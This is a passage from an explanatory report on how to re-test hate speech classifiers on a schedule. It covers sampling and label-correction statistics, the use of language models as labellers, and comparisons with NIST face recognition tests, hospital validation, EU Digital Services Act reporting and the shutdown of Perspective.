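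The estimate depends heavily on the four hateful posts in the second group. If annotators had found eight, the estimated recall would be 54%. A sample chosen this way also suits the classifiers that helped choose it. If next year's classifier catches hate that all the current ones miss, the evidence for its advantage will come from those same few posts.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year. The system estimates the share of views that goes to content that breaks a given rule. It samples each item with probability proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's own classifiers. A small constant added to the score gives even the safest-looking items some chance of selection.

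For three kinds of violation, Pinterest's samples weighted by both views and a risk score contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. The number of labels needed does not fall by the same factor, because the violations carry unequal weights. In a simulation, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, about as much as collecting 3.4 times as many labels would. Relying on the score much more strongly made that interval 2.9 times wider, because a few low-scoring violations then had very large weights. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a risk score that had become less accurate, the estimates stayed correct on average, but the interval widened by up to 63%.

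In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divide the items into groups, for example by predicted category, and label a number from each group in proportion to its size. Within a group, they favour items whose scores suggest the classifier is likely to get them wrong, then reweight the results to correct for the uneven selection. Random sampling would have needed about 1.4 times as many labels to estimate the error rate equally precisely on a set of credit records, and about nine times as many on images of handwritten digits. The gain depends on how well the scores predict mistakes. On a set of breast cancer records, favouring items by score without grouping them first was slightly worse than random sampling.

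These figures are for prevalence and overall error rates. For recall, *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a test of a text classifier for a rare category. Taking 60 texts from each of ten groups and reweighting them reduced the typical error in estimated recall from 3.4 points to 1.4. Random sampling would need about six times as many labels to get the error that low.

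### Correcting machine labels with human ones

A language model can label far more posts than people can, but it makes mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a way to use its labels without trusting them. A model labels a large sample, people label a small random part of it, and the difference between the two on that part corrects the total. For prevalence, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula as

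estimate = machine share in the large sample − (machine share − human share in the small sample).

Suppose a model labels 2.5% of 200,000 posts as hateful. In a random sample of 20,000 of those posts, the model labels 2.6% as hateful and people label 0.8% as hateful. The model's figure for the sample is 1.8 percentage points higher than people's, so subtracting 1.8 from 2.5 gives an estimate that 0.7% of all the posts are hateful. To estimate recall, organisers can apply the same correction to the share of posts that are hateful and to the share that are both hateful and flagged, then divide the second by the first.

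The estimate is right on average however bad the machine labels are, but it can be less precise than one from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the machine labels less influence when they are poor. The table shows how many human labels each method needs at a prevalence of 0.7%, compared with using no machine labels. It assumes a model with 80% recall and an unlimited supply of machine labels.

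| Model's false-positive rate | Original method | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.0 times as many | 17% fewer |
| 0.2% | 51% fewer | 59% fewer |

At this prevalence, a false-positive rate of 2% makes most of the model's "hateful" labels wrong, and correcting for these errors adds more uncertainty than the machine labels remove. For rare categories, organisers should therefore choose a labelling model mainly for its low false-positive rate.

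Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the labelling model is no more accurate than the model under test, no correction of this kind can save more than half of the human labels. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. Machine labels therefore help least with the strongest classifiers, which are the most interesting to test.

The saving measured in a recent paper is also modest. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) used three inexpensive language models to help estimate the share of misinformation in a set of news headlines. The new method needed 616 human labels to produce a 95% interval ten points wide, and the best competing method needed 742. A random sample of fixed size would need only about 380 human labels and no machine labels for an interval of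 that width, but the new method's interval remains valid if researchers check the results repeatedly and stop when they are satisfied. Misinformation made up 55% of the headlines, so the result is little evidence of the savings at 0.7%.

*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to tests of yes-or-no classifiers, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with free software for planning sample sizes. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the machine predictions must not depend on the human labels that correct them. This requirement is easy to break. If organisers adjust the model's instructions until it agrees with 2,000 human labels, then use the same labels to estimate its error, the model will look too accurate and the interval will be too narrow.

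### When one classifier grades another

Using machine labels without human correction is riskier. If the labelling model misses most hateful posts in romanised Hindi, as the guard models did, a classifier that misses the same posts will score higher than a better one that flags them. Collecting more machine labels will only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Something similar happened with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it and describe a circular process in which researchers labelled training data with Perspective's scores, trained models on those labels, and then used Perspective to grade the models. A model that had learned Perspective's mistakes could score well because the test contained the same mistakes. Some developers also used Perspective to remove toxic text from language models' training data. It wrongly flagged a lot of African-American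 English and writing about gay and transgender people, so the filter removed much of this harmless text, and a later test with Perspective could not reveal the loss. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels for new evaluations where possible.

Current language models are better labellers than Perspective in some settings. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest's model came within about 3% of human reviewers' accuracy and cut the cost per label by about 95%. But Pinterest's experts wrote and tested detailed instructions for each rule, and people there still check a random sample of the labels. Without such checks, results can be much worse. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) had Anthropic's Haiku label 1.25 million comments on English-language news articles. Haiku caught 65% of the comments that people had labelled toxic, but also flagged 19% of the others, for a total of 22% of all comments.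 These figures imply that people had labelled only about 8% toxic, so nearly four in five of Haiku's flags were on comments that people had not considered toxic.

If organisers know a model's recall r and false-positive rate f, they can correct its measured prevalence with the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f).

With a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%, a measured prevalence of 2.55% is corrected to 0.7%. If the organisers mistakenly use a false-positive rate of 1.8%, they get 0.96% instead. For a rare category, a small error in the false-positive rate causes a large relative error in the corrected prevalence, so organisers have to measure that rate on many harmless posts from the same locale.

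People who speak languages with little labelled data would gain most from reliable machine labels, but the evidence for these languages is discouraging. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (February 2026) tested 17 language models on 5,000 samples of Bangla hate speech, without giving them any examples. The models often confused the labels, showed bias, and gave different answers after small changes in the wording of the instructions. Larger models were not consistently more reliable. Newer models may well do better, but organisers should not assume so for a particular language. A few hundred hateful posts with human labels from the locale would show how much a model misses there. Until someone has done that check, it is safer to use machine labels to choose which posts people should read than to judge whether the classifier's answers are right.

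Changing the labelling model makes rounds harder to compare, even if the model is good. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had different models judge the same answers on four datasets. Judgements clearly improved between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up, but not with further increases in size or across successive MiniMax releases. Taking a vote over repeated judgements from one model added little when its errors were correlated. Organisers who use machine labels should archive the labelling model with the reference classifiers and, when they replace it, have both the old and new models label some of the same posts.

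### Savings that do not reduce labelling

Several other methods, such as Sort & Search, mainly save computing time. They are useful when each answer takes a lot of computation, as with a large language model, but most of them need items that people have already labelled.

Item response theory can identify the most informative items. In a common extension of the Rasch model, an item's information is

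I = a² × P(1 − P),

where P is the model's chance of getting the item right and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. For equal values of a, an item with a 50% chance of success provides about five times as much information as one with a 95% chance. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied this to six safety benchmarks for language models. They chose each model's next item according to its earlier answers. On AIR-Bench 2024, six items out of 5,694 were enough to rank the models almost as the full benchmark did, with a correlation of 0.91.

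That is a 99.9% reduction, but 38 randomly chosen items gave a correlation of 0.93, so most of the reduction was possible because the benchmark is far longer than a ranking requires. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive method had not reached it with 3,000. Ranking models also requires less precision than estimating an error rate. Spagliardi and colleagues caution that an item's values of a and difficulty depend on which models they tested, so a set chosen with this year's classifiers may work poorly for later ones.

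Another approach is to reuse earlier models' answers. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, run a new model on a few questions and compare its answers with stored answers from models with known full scores. They place the models on a map, with models that answer alike close together, and predict the new model's score from its position. With 16 questions from a medical exam, the prediction was off by 6.6 points on average, while the plain score on those questions was off by 8.7.

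They report that the method can need less than a tenth as many questions, but the largest savings occur where no method is very accurate. On legal questions, asking one question gave an average error of 9.0 points, slightly better than plain scoring with 16. Guessing the average score of the other models, with no questions asked, gave an error of 9.3 points. On mathematics with 64 questions, the map alone was worse than plain scoring. A hate speech classifier's yes-or-no answer also reveals much less about it than a paragraph of text reveals about a language model, so the method has less information to use.

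*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) tested a simpler kind of reuse on 574 runs of one benchmark at Meta. If a question had nearly always passed or nearly always failed in the previous week, the method assumed the same result again. Running 69% of the questions and assuming the results of the rest gave an average error of 1.54 points, compared with 0.93 points for running a random 67% and ignoring the rest. This assumption is an especially bad idea in re-testing, which is meant to check whether old results still hold. The exception is an unchanged downloaded classifier, whose stored answers to old posts are the same as it would give now.

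Choosing questions adaptively was more accurate, but Meta adopted a fixed subset of questions, spread evenly from easy to hard, because it is simpler to run and lets developers compare results question by question. She and Lin recommend running the full benchmark from time to time to check that the subset still represents it.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods need no new labels at all. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes one that reweights an old labelled test set to resemble current posts. Each old post gets the weight

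weight = how common such posts are now / how common they were then.

Suppose 10% of last year's posts contained emoji, and a classifier was wrong on 6% of those and 2% of the others, for an overall error rate of 2.4%. If 30% of this year's posts contain emoji, counting each old post with emoji three times and each of the others 0.78 times gives an estimated error rate of 3.2% for this year.

The calculation assumes that posts which look the same should still get the same label. If "gammon" becomes an insult, the old harmless labels are wrong, and reweighting them gives a wrong estimate that looks reliable. Methods that rely on the classifier's confidence scores fail in the same way. An unchanged classifier still assigns high confidence to "gammon" being harmless, so its estimated recall does not fall when it starts missing insults. Entirely new expressions cause a different problem, since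 the old test set contains no similar posts to reweight.

Label-free methods are more useful as alarms. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and Yang, 2025) adapts control charts, which factories use to notice when a process leaves its normal range, to watch for changes in unlabelled data. Such an alarm, or a fall in the familiarity score that Alkhalifa and colleagues tested, could prompt organisers to label extra posts in one locale, but a lack of alarms is weak evidence that a classifier still works.

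### False alarms

Comparing results in twelve locales every quarter makes 48 comparisons a year. At the 5% level, an average of 2.4 of them will show a significant change even if nothing has changed. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 91%. A benchmark that published every significant result would regularly report that classifiers had become worse in places where they had not.

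The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. A change then counts as significant only if its p-value, the chance of a difference at least that large when nothing has changed, is below about 0.001. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5% or less, but it makes real changes harder to detect. A fall in recall from 60% to 50% would take about 830 hateful posts per round to detect, instead of 385.

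The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. Organisers sort the 48 p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 0.05/48, the second with 2 × 0.05/48, and so on. They report the change with the last p-value below its limit and all the changes before it. If the smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.0028 and 0.02, the limits are about 0.0010, 0.0021, 0.0031 and 0.0042, so the first three changes count. Under Bonferroni, only the first would count. The procedure is designed to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the reported changes. That guarantee is only approximate here, because each quarter's sample appears in two comparisons, so one odd sample can produce both a false fall and a false recovery.

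After a significant result, organisers can also label new random posts from both quarters and announce a change only if the new samples confirm it. They would need new posts from both because the fluke may have been in the earlier quarter. Checking 2.4 false alarms a year this way would take about 96,000 extra posts, adding 10% to the total for the four regular rounds.

None of these corrections accounts for labelling errors or unusual news. Dobi and colleagues found that, for many kinds of violation, labelling decisions and changing topics caused more of the variation in daily figures than sampling did. When an alert goes off at Pinterest, the system relabels the same items, and experts check those with the most influence on the result. The team running a hate speech benchmark could do the same before paying for new samples.

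### How often to run a round

Slow declines do not justify frequent rounds. If a classifier's recall falls by three points a year from 60%, it loses about 0.75 points a quarter. Detecting a drop that small between two quarters would take about 67,000 hateful posts per round. At average prevalence, finding that many through random sampling would require labeling nearly ten million posts.

It is better to spread the sampling over the year and combine the results. Four quarterly samples of 20,000 contain about 560 hateful posts at average prevalence. That gives a 92% chance of detecting a ten-point fall from one year to the next, compared with 39% from one quarter to the next. In a locale like Kenya, the year-to-year chance is still only 44%, so organisers there need reweighted sampling, larger samples or results combined over several years.

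Sudden problems need a quicker check than a yearly score. Re-scoring a control set every week can catch an unannounced update. When a new slur appears, organisers can collect a few dozen examples within days and see which classifiers miss them. If a classifier catches only 10 of 50, the 95% interval for its recall on that slur runs from about 11% to 33%, which is precise enough for a warning.

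## Where are deployed classifiers already re-tested on a schedule?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run continuing public tests of face recognition since 2017. In medicine, researchers have proposed that each hospital regularly test the classifiers it uses. EU law requires online platforms to publish error rates for their automated moderation at fixed intervals. Of these three examples, only the NIST tests use the same hidden test items for competing classifiers.

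### How a developer enters NIST's tests

A face recognition algorithm compares two photographs and returns a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system treats them as showing the same person. NIST tests these algorithms for two uses, verification and identification. Verification compares one pair of photographs, as when a border gate checks a traveller against a passport. Identification searches for one person in a gallery that may hold hundreds of thousands of photographs.

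The January 2021 identification version of NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* does not allow anonymous entries. Developers send NIST encrypted, compiled software, and NIST publishes the results under their names. A developer can withdraw without leaving a record only before NIST receives the software, which makes it hard to hide a bad result. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* adds that developers must first adapt their software to a public programming interface and run it through a validation package.

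This arrangement protects both sides' secrets. NIST (2020) describes the entries as black boxes, so it doesn't explain how they work. The developers don't need to see the test photographs, because the software runs on NIST's hardware. If providers of online hate speech classifiers also submitted their software, testers could keep the test posts private. But a company that sells access to a large language model might well refuse to hand over the model.

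Face recognition companies have a commercial reason to agree to NIST testing. According to Biometric Update, many public and private contracts require a NIST evaluation, and buyers often expect one even when the contract doesn't. The agreement sets no fee, but developers cannot claim compensation for their labour or equipment. The government supplies the photographs. infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019) reports that NIST used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people in a large 2019 study of demographic differences. The images came from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, and none came from social media or video surveillance. In one of its reports on identification, NIST also thanks US Customs and Border Protection, which uses face recognition, for its support.

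NIST tests entries to its face evaluation as they arrive, rather than in an annual round, and adds the results to its public tables. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, updated April 2025), each developer may make one submission every four months in the main categories. In August 2025, Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reported a pause in testing. Singal (2026), in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, reported in October that new participants in the identification test must first reach a minimum accuracy in verification.

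### What the current results show

Developers put similarity scores on different scales, and a score is not the probability that two photographs match, so a threshold of 0.8 would mean something different for each algorithm. NIST sets a separate threshold for each algorithm so that all of them wrongly match the same share of pairs showing different people, then compares how many true matches each one misses. Hate speech testers could do the same by setting each classifier's threshold to give the same false-positive rate, such as 1%, and comparing recall.

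The table shows the share of true matches that algorithms missed, as of October 2026. NIST's verification table then listed 451 developers, with one algorithm each. The figures come from *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a summary of NIST's results by Neurotechnology, a company that takes part in the tests.

| Photographs compared | False matches allowed | Best algorithm misses | Median algorithm misses |
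|---|---|---|---|
| Police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with heads turned at least 45 degrees apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and unsupervised kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

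At the same rate of false matches, the best algorithm on kiosk photographs misses more than seven times as many matches as a middling one does on mugshots. For a buyer, finding the test that most resembles the intended use therefore matters at least as much as finding the leader on any one test. The mugshot test also barely separates the best algorithms. Neurotechnology's entry misses 0.22% of matches, just 0.02 percentage points more than the leader. Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*, reported in August that the leading algorithms were scoring increasingly alike on the mature benchmarks and that competition was moving to difficult photographs and demographic differences.

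Frequent updates to NIST's FRTE 1:1 do not always change its leaders. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* found the leaders in March 2026 largely unchanged since January. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that they had shifted by September.

### New algorithms, mostly old photographs

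NIST's updates mainly add algorithms and usually keep the same photographs. An algorithm tested last year can therefore be compared directly with one submitted this month, without the linking methods that new test items require.

NIST occasionally replaces its test photographs. NIST (2019) dropped the mugshots it had used since February 2017 because a newer set had more reliable identity labels, and measured miss rates fell substantially. Wrong labels on 0.3% of the same-person pairs would add more apparent misses than today's best algorithm makes on mugshots. Anyone who treated the scores from before and after the change as a single trend would have mistaken the effect of better labels for an improvement in the algorithms.

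The newer mugshots also span 17 years, so NIST can measure how ageing affects recognition without waiting years for new photos. In the October 2026 results, a gap of at least 12 years raises the median algorithm's miss rate from 0.44% to 0.61% and makes no real difference to the best. A hate speech benchmark that keeps the date of every post could test a new classifier on several years of language at once.

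Fixed test items suit face recognition better than hate speech detection, however. Two photographs of one person will always show the same person, whereas a harmless post can become an insult when a word changes its meaning. Cameras and poses change, but faces have no equivalent of the new words people invent to get past moderators. A hate speech benchmark that copied NIST's fixed collections would make results easier to compare over time, but it would lose most of its ability to test whether classifiers detect new slurs.

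A fixed collection also gives developers repeated feedback. A company that enters three versions a year can keep whichever scores best, even though it never sees a photograph, so some of its apparent progress may be luck on that collection. This probably has little effect on overall scores when the collection is very large, but it would matter more for a locale with only 40 hateful posts.

NIST's results also do not show how well an installed system works. The agreement allows software that nobody sells or uses, as long as it is stable, and NIST describes the entries as laboratory prototypes. A police force may be running an older version with a different threshold and worse cameras. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a slide deck last updated in December 2025, therefore recommends also testing the operational system, including with large numbers of offline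 searches.

### Errors by region of birth

Most of NIST's photographs are labelled with a country of birth but not an ethnicity. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) used country of birth as a rough substitute for race, and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration. This excluded countries such as France, Britain and the United States, where birthplace is a weaker guide to ancestry. The results therefore describe groups of people and do not provide a score for each country where the software might be installed.

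For verification, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* divides people into 50 groups, by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. To measure false matches, NIST compares high-quality portraits of different people from the same group. This is a harder test than comparing random strangers, who often differ in sex or age. NIST publishes each algorithm's best and worst rates, the ratio between them, and several measures of how much the rates vary.

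False match rates can differ greatly between demographic groups. The slides show results for an Innovatrics algorithm using a single threshold meant to produce about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. The actual rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. Biometric Update listed Innovatrics among the most accurate developers in March 2026, possibly for a later version. An algorithm can therefore score very well overall even if its threshold produces far too many false matches for some groups.

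False matches matter even more in identification, because each search gives the algorithm many chances to make one. If false matches occur mostly within a group, then roughly

false-alarm rate = number of gallery photographs from the group × false-match rate for the group.

The false-alarm rate here is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that still return a match. When this rate is small, it roughly equals the number of people of the same sex in the gallery multiplied by the false-match rate for that sex. In NIST's invented example, a gallery contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the false-match rate is 1 in 100,000 for women and 1 in 10 million for men. The false-alarm rate is then about 20% for women (18% by the exact formula) and 0.8% for men, although women are the minority in the gallery.

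The size of each group distorts comparisons between groups much as prevalence distorts precision. NIST's current identification test covers both sexes and four regions: East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. Its gallery contains about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 Eastern European women and 11,000 West African women. The slides give examples of false-alarm rates about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. Dividing by the number of women from each region brings the first ratio down to about 60 and raises the second to about 50. The two ratios, so different at first, become almost equal. (This calculation is not NIST's, and it assumes that the number of photographs per woman is similar in each region.)

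NIST publishes both the false-alarm rates for its gallery and estimates of the underlying false-match rates. This is much like reporting precision at a locale's own prevalence and at a common prevalence. NIST cautions that the estimates can be wrong for algorithms that do not compare the photograph with every gallery entry in turn.

Developers can avoid such gaps. For another algorithm in the slides, no group's false-alarm rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. NIST reports that some developers have reduced the differences since 2019, but Singal still found disparities in September 2026. Seven years of published results have evidently not made every developer fix the problem, but they let buyers avoid the worst algorithms. NIST advises operators to set the threshold for the group with the most false alarms. This protects that group, but a stricter threshold misses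 more true matches in every group.

Critics have argued that NIST's photographs are too good to represent real use. According to the slides, false-match rates are high for some groups even with well-lit, frontal portraits. That is a convincing reply for false matches. The critics have a stronger case on missed matches, since NIST agrees that poor photographs raise the miss rate, and the kiosk results show by how much.

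### Medicine: a test at every hospital

NIST tests every algorithm centrally. For medicine, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) proposes instead that each hospital test a classifier on its own patients before using it, and repeat the test for as long as it stays in use. Developers of a medical classifier usually try to show that it works elsewhere by testing it once on patients from another hospital, which researchers call external validation. Youssef and colleagues argue that success at one outside hospital does not establish that the classifier will work at the next.

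Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, has a classifier that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), by Wong, Otles and colleagues, reports a test of it at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its AUC there was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported and 0.5 for random guessing. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays. The classifier raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis, so its recall was 33% and its precision 12%.

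A different definition of sepsis might explain part of the lower AUC, but a difference in prevalence cannot, because prevalence does not affect AUC. Whatever the cause, the hospital needed to know the local result, because its staff had to deal with about eight alerts for every patient with sepsis the classifier identified.

Under this proposal, the hospital pays for the testing and keeps the records, and new patients renew the test set without extra data collection. Ordinary care usually reveals who became ill, including patients for whom the classifier raised no alert, so hospitals can measure recall. With Michigan's 2,552 cases, the margin of error on recall is under two percentage points. Content moderators normally see only posts that a classifier or a user has flagged, so their records show little about the hate speech that was missed.

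Medical labels can be misleading when staff act on a classifier's alerts. If an alert prompts early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, a useful warning may look like a false alarm in the records. A hospital that re-tests the classifier therefore has to allow for the effect of staff's actions. Something similar can happen on a platform if people learn which insults it removes and stop writing them.

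The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has directed its requests mainly at manufacturers. In draft guidance of January 2025, it recommended that applications to market AI-enabled devices describe how the manufacturer will monitor performance after release. The FDA also lets manufacturers seek advance authorisation for specified updates by submitting a plan for testing each change. In September 2025 it asked the public how best to measure the performance of these devices in real use and detect when it declines. Draft guidance is not binding, and none of these steps requires every hospital to re-test its classifiers.

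Local tests help other hospitals only if someone shares the results. Rao and colleagues raised the general problem of sharing results in NIST's report on monitoring deployed AI systems (AI 800-4). Hospitals cannot freely publish patients' records, but they can publish recall, precision and the number of cases. Organisers in different countries could likewise publish results from private test sets, if they used the same labelling rules and reported the same measures.

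### The Digital Services Act: a timetable without a common test

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires yearly reports on automated moderation. Under Article 42, the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months and break down their accuracy and error rates by each official language of the member states. This is more often than most researchers could afford to run such tests, and it covers many languages that have few public test sets.

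However, the breakdown does not match locales. It combines German posts from Austria and Germany into one figure, although the two countries' slang differs. Arabic is not an official language of any member state, so a platform can comply without reporting how well it moderates Arabic posts written in Europe.

Reporting by language is also of limited use without a common way to measure errors. Suppose a platform's classifier removes 100,000 German posts and 1,000 Maltese ones, and 10% of the removals in each language are mistakes. The platform might estimate its error rate from the removals it reverses after users appeal. In the invented figures below, German speakers are more likely to appeal.

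| | German | Maltese |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly removed | 10,000 | 100 |
| Share of wrong removals reversed on appeal | 20% | 5% |
| Error rate based on appeals | 2% | 0.5% |
| True share of removals that were wrong | 10% | 10% |

Moderation seems four times as reliable in Maltese only because fewer Maltese speakers appealed successfully. If a second platform with an equally good classifier had staff check a random sample of removals, it might report an error rate of about 10% in both languages. It would look much worse than the first platform because it measured its mistakes more honestly. Neither method would count hateful posts that the classifier missed.

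Small samples are also a problem for small languages. If the second platform checked 100 removals in each language, its estimates would have a margin of error of about plus or minus six percentage points. It could easily check more German posts, but Maltese had only 1,000 removals, and even checking all of them would cover only one reporting period. The result might not hold in the next.

The European Commission has introduced common templates for these reports, which apply to data from July 2025. The templates make the figures easier to find and line up, but the figures are still not comparable because, as Wei and colleagues observed, the Act does not specify how to measure accuracy.

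Platforms pay for this reporting and hold the data. Each period's figures come from new posts, so they can reflect current language, but outsiders cannot re-run the measurement or check a label. A shared test set could partly solve this problem if platforms ran their classifiers on it privately, at the thresholds they actually use, and published the results beside their own figures. The Act does not require this. Someone independent would also have to supervise the test, since a platform that held the posts could train on them before reporting its score.

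## What does it take to keep such a benchmark running?

Official testing schemes have a government agency or a law behind them. A benchmark run by researchers depends on classifiers, posts and money that other people control, and it can lose any of them at short notice. Researchers who relied on the Perspective classifier, for example, are about to lose access to it.

### What disappears with Perspective

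Jigsaw will switch off Perspective on 31 December 2026, saying that AI has advanced and that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. It stopped accepting requests for access or higher query limits after February and will not help users move to another service.

Hartmann and colleagues sorted their 241 papers by how researchers had used Perspective. It was one of the classifiers being tested in 83 papers, and another 18 were critiques of it. The other 140 used it as a working tool: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion, and 29 to filter training data. After the closure, nobody can repeat those measurements or extend them to new text. Papers that tested Perspective against human labels are less affected, because the labels remain.

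To limit the damage, Hartmann and colleagues sent about 6.2 million texts from 77 public datasets to Perspective between May and August 2026, and saved scores for 5.9 million. Most of the rest were in languages that Perspective does not support, such as Turkish and Finnish. The collection includes the *HateDay* tweets and the Reddit posts from *Hatevolution*, so researchers can still compare later classifiers with Perspective on those posts. But the saved scores don't cover newer posts, so they cannot replace running Perspective as a reference classifier.

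The scores also cover only the summer of 2026. Jigsaw publishes no version number, so the time of each query is the only clue to which model produced a score. Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation doesn't mention. To compare the new classifier fairly on long comments, researchers would have to cut its input off at the same point. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models and its instructions to annotators. With the models, researchers could keep scoring new posts.

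### Ten requirements for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues drew up ten requirements for a replacement, each in response to something that went wrong with Perspective.

| Requirement | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Every result names the exact model, dataset and measure, and people can cite a fixed version |
| Validity | The makers state what the tool measures and where it stops being suitable |
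| Contextuality | Users can tell the tool who is speaking, who the target is and what came before |
| Uncertainty | The score reflects how far people agree about a text |
| Multilinguality | The makers test each language and report it separately |
| Independence | No company controls the tool, and nobody uses it both to label training data and to grade the resulting models |
| Transparency | Outsiders can inspect the model, its training data, the labelling rules and the annotators' backgrounds |
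| Legitimacy | Affected communities help to define toxicity, and their disagreements stay visible |
| Accountability | Independent auditors keep testing the tool, and the maintainers publish what they fixed |
| Sustainability | Several funders share the cost, so that no single one can end the service |

According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available classifier meets the first two requirements together. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, so it uses Jigsaw's vague definition of toxicity, and it covers seven languages to Perspective's 18. OpenAI's moderation classifier fails on reproducibility, because the model behind its name can change, and also on validity. Guard models such as Llama Guard let users write their own definition of harm, which helps with context, but the results then depend on how that definition is worded, and few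 people track its versions.

The list of requirements comes from the failures of one unusually well-documented tool, and nobody has built anything to meet it or estimated the cost. The requirements are for tools used to measure, so a classifier doesn't have to meet them to be tested. A benchmark should include OpenAI's classifier, whatever its faults, because people use it. The requirements matter more for the benchmark itself, because its posts and labels are used to measure the classifiers.

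### Access to the classifiers

An online classifier may change during a round. To detect this, organisers can score the same control set just before and just after the round. If the scores match, the same version probably handled the whole round. A control set of 1,000 posts requires 2,000 extra requests per classifier. Testing more often would catch more changes, but *GardenBench* (2026), a small daily test for language models, notes that the rising cost of running benchmarks conflicts with the need to run them frequently.

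Query limits lengthen a round, which makes the classifier more likely to change before the round ends. A round the size of *HateDay*, with 240,000 posts, would take under three days at one request a second, but 24 days at 10,000 requests a day. Organisers can ask for a higher limit, which makes them dependent on the provider's goodwill, or send a smaller sample and accept wider margins of error.

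Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine companies had terms that restrict testing or could be read that way. Organisers can ask for written permission, but providers that expect a poor result have the most reason to refuse, and leaving them out would make the benchmark's average look too good. Organisers could publish the names of those that refuse, so that buyers would at least know a result is missing. Buyers could also make permission to test a condition of their contracts, much as they do with face recognition.

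### Posts that disappear

Hartmann and colleagues report that platforms have cut back researchers' access to data since 2024. Organisers who lose access can use public forums or ask volunteers to donate the posts they see. Both are cheaper than a legal agreement with a platform, but neither gives a random sample of that platform's traffic. A benchmark that switches to donated posts should therefore start a new series of results.

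Old test sets also shrink. Many researchers publish only post IDs, so anyone who wants the text has to fetch it from the platform and can't get posts that have been deleted. Hateful posts probably disappear faster than others because platforms remove them. Suppose a test set has 20,000 posts, of which 140 are hateful, and two years later half of the hateful posts and a tenth of the rest are gone. Prevalence drops from 0.7% to 0.4%, and the precision of a classifier with 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate drops from 22% to 14%, although neither the classifier nor the language has changed. Recall may fall as well, since the hateful posts still online are likely to be the ones that moderators and their classifiers found hardest to spot.

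The remedy is to keep the full text on a secure server and run new classifiers there. Someone then has to maintain the server, decide who may use it, and handle authors' requests to remove their posts. Where a platform's terms forbid storing deleted posts, organisers can still keep each classifier's outputs and compare classifiers only on the posts they all processed.

### Secret posts, published late

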